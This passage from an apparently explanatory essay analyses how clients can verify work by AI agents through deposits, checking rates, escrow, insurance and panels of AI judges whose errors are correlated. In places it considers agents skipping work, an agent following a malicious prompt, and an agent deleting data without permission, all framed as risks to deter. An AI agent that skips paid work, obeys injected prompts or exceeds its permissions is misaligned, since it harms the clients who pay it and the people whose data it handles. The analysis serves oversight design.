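Take units of $50, so that P = 10 is the $500 payment, c = 4 is $200 of work and D = 10 is a $500 deposit. With a perfect check, q must be at least 4/20 = 0.2, so A has to check one job in five. With m = 0.2 and a = 0.05, q rises to 4/(0.75 × 20), or about 0.27. The table adds a third check with m = 0.63, roughly what the verdicts of METR's maintainers implied for ordinary software tests:

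| Check | Share of jobs to check, with a $500 deposit | Share of jobs to check, without a deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 20% | 40% |
| m = 0.2, a = 0.05 | 27% | 53% |
| m = 0.63, a = 0.05 | 63% | Impossible (125%) |

With weak tests and no deposit, cheating pays even if A checks every job. Running the tests costs A almost nothing, and if A always runs them, a $125 deposit is enough to make up for their weakness, because 0.32 × (10 + 2.5) = 4.

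No deposit helps once m + a reaches 1, so A needs a better check. If a check misses 60% of bad work and rejects 40% of good work, it rejects both kinds at the same rate. Honest and dishonest firms then lose their deposits equally often, and doing the work only adds to a firm's costs.

The deposit in the framework's sample bid is only 0.50 USDC (a digital currency tied to the dollar) on a job priced at 5.00. If the work costs $2.00, this deposit reduces the share of jobs that A must check from 40% to 36%, assuming a perfect check. It may discourage junk bids, one of the uses Tomašev and colleagues suggest for such deposits, but it does little to deter skipped work.

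False alarms also cost honest firms money. *TAO* (2025), a design for checking neural-network computations, requires the reward to cover the cost of the work plus the expected loss from wrongful penalties. For B's firm, with m = 0.2 and a = 0.05, that loss averages about $13 a job. With a $4,500 deposit, A could cut its checks to 5% of jobs without changing that average. But the firm would lose $5,000 about once in 375 jobs instead of $1,000 once in 75, and a small firm might not survive the larger loss.

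Sometimes a second agent can serve as the check. *Efficient Query Verification on Outsourced Data* (2012) has a database owner occasionally send the same query to two servers and compare the answers. With payment P, fine F and gain from cheating G, the owner needs to do this with probability

G / (2F + 2P + G).

With G = 4 and F = P = 10, that is one query in eleven, so checking adds only 9% to the bill. But if one server is dishonest, the other no longer has an incentive to be honest.

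The condition also assumes that a cheating firm gains only the cost it saves. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019) describes TrueBit, a system that inspired part of the DeepMind proposal. The paper states that no penalty scheme can deter everyone who profits outside the system from a wrong result. If B's firm could sell the company's customer records for $10,000, a $500 deposit wouldn't stop it, so narrow permissions would protect the company better.

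A deposit also doesn't prevent an honest misreading of the tax rule. B's model has no money to lose. The firm does, and it can respond by using a better model or testing more carefully, but the deposit gives it a reason to do so only for mistakes it expects somebody to find.

### Firms that can't afford a deposit

A new firm may be good at tax software but not have $500 for a deposit. Tomašev and colleagues would let agents with little reputation work under tighter limits, such as caps on transaction value, and earn more freedom over time. Others have proposed replacements for the deposit.

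*A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) proposes holding back each payment for a few days and using the money as the deposit. Suppose a worker earns $10 a job, does ten jobs a day and waits five days for its pay, and cheating on a job saves it $4. On the first job only $10 is at stake, so 40% of such jobs must be checked to remove the gain from cheating, even if a check always catches it. After five days $500 is at stake, and checking 0.8% of jobs is enough. At a hundred jobs a day, the money at stake grows tenfold and the required share falls to a tenth, so the number of checks per day stays the same. A worker that gets caught can return under a new name, but its deposit starts again from zero. This suits agents that do many small jobs, but it wouldn't help with a single repair.

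An insurer could also carry the risk. Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, compare this to the performance bonds that construction firms buy. They argue that escrow is enough when the client can lose only the fee, but not when the agent controls the client's money before anyone can check the result. In their example, an agent converts $10 into Canadian dollars for a $2.00 fee. The client pays a $0.20 premium, and the agent deposits $1.

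The premium is the expected loss that the deposit doesn't cover, plus a margin. For a repair with a 2% chance of causing a $5,000 loss, and a $500 deposit, it would be

0.02 × ($5,000 − $500) = $90

before the margin, which is a lot on a $500 job. The insurer also has to estimate the 2%, and few agents have a record long enough for that. Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs but did not calibrate them to real failure rates, so the simulation can't show whether such insurance would be profitable.

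The payments firm Ant International already sells something similar. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts*, it covers all losses when an agent with one of its accounts follows a malicious prompt or misreads an instruction.

### Panels that make the same mistakes

If a dispute reaches a panel of AI agents, its size may give false confidence. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. If φ is the average correlation between two models' errors, k models are worth

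k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, that is 2.18. However many models join, the total can't exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been below one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. The panel scored 72.0%, barely above its best model's 71.8%, and on two other sets of questions the best model scored higher than the panel. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten other models provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges, and that using different model families or prompts did not remove the shared errors.

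These were questions of wording, on which people often disagree too, so a panel that can run the repaired code should do better. But the results weigh against rewarding judges for agreeing with the majority. If four of five judges miss the invoices with two discounts, the one that finds them loses its reward. A panel should include at least one person or conventional program, and a judge in the minority should be able to present its evidence before anyone pays.

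### Escrow in practice

Escrow for agents already exists. Xiong and colleagues describe Virtuals' Agent Commerce Protocol, which holds clients' payments in one shared escrow contract. The contract pays the worker after deducting fees for the platform and the evaluator. A proposed Ethereum standard, ERC-8183, works similarly, with the client funding a job and an evaluator deciding whether the money goes to the worker or back to the client.

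*SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 systems and standards of this kind, including AP2. Seven limited the acceptance of wrong work only under additional conditions, and five did not limit it at all. Correct work can also go unpaid. In ERC-8183 and the Virtuals protocol, B's firm has no established way to get paid within a set time if the evaluator refuses to approve correct work. In 840 test runs of complete workflows, problems kept arising between the check and the payment, where correct work was not accepted or the payment did not reflect valid evidence.

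In the invoicing repair, an escrow contract that pays when C's results are approved would need to compare the hashes to avoid paying for code that B edited after the tests. A should also hold back some of the payment until complete invoices are correct, because separately checked parts may not work together.

Other designs pay on narrower evidence. *TessPay* (2026) pays a worker that proves it carried out the task, and otherwise refunds the client. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a prototype that compensates the client if an agent breaks a stated rule, for example by deleting data without permission. These designs could help the company if C never ran the tests or B misused a login, but neither would catch a wrong tax calculation.

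de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026), in *RAILS*, make the general objection that escrow waits for a condition but can't determine whether it has been met. They work for a company that proposes its own protocol for this step, but the objection is sound. Their protocol lets the parties set a minimum standard of evidence, so A could insist that B's own report never releases the money.

### When checking costs more than the job

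Suppose an engineer charges $150 to review a repair. If A has to check 27% of jobs, reviews cost about $40 per job on average, which is reasonable for a $500 repair but far too much for a $5 one. Tomašev and colleagues accept that small jobs can't justify this expense, and they would let short, predictable, low-stakes tasks below a "complexity floor" skip most of the safeguards. Above the floor, they suggest tiers of service, with cheap delegation for routine work and expensive assurance for critical work.

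The proposal identifies two dangers in tiers. Safety could become a luxury that poorer users can't afford, and agents that compete on price could drop any check the client doesn't notice. It recommends a minimum level of reliability for every user and mandatory checks for certain tasks, such as financial transactions and handling health data. It doesn't specify how high the minimum should be, who would enforce it across borders, or who would pay for it on a $5 job.

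The mandatory checks should depend on what a mistake could cost, not on the price of the job. A $5 change to one line of the code that calculates tax can overcharge as many customers as a $500 repair. Running forty sample invoices after every change would cost the company almost nothing, and the company could then use the engineer only for changes to how discounts and tax are calculated.
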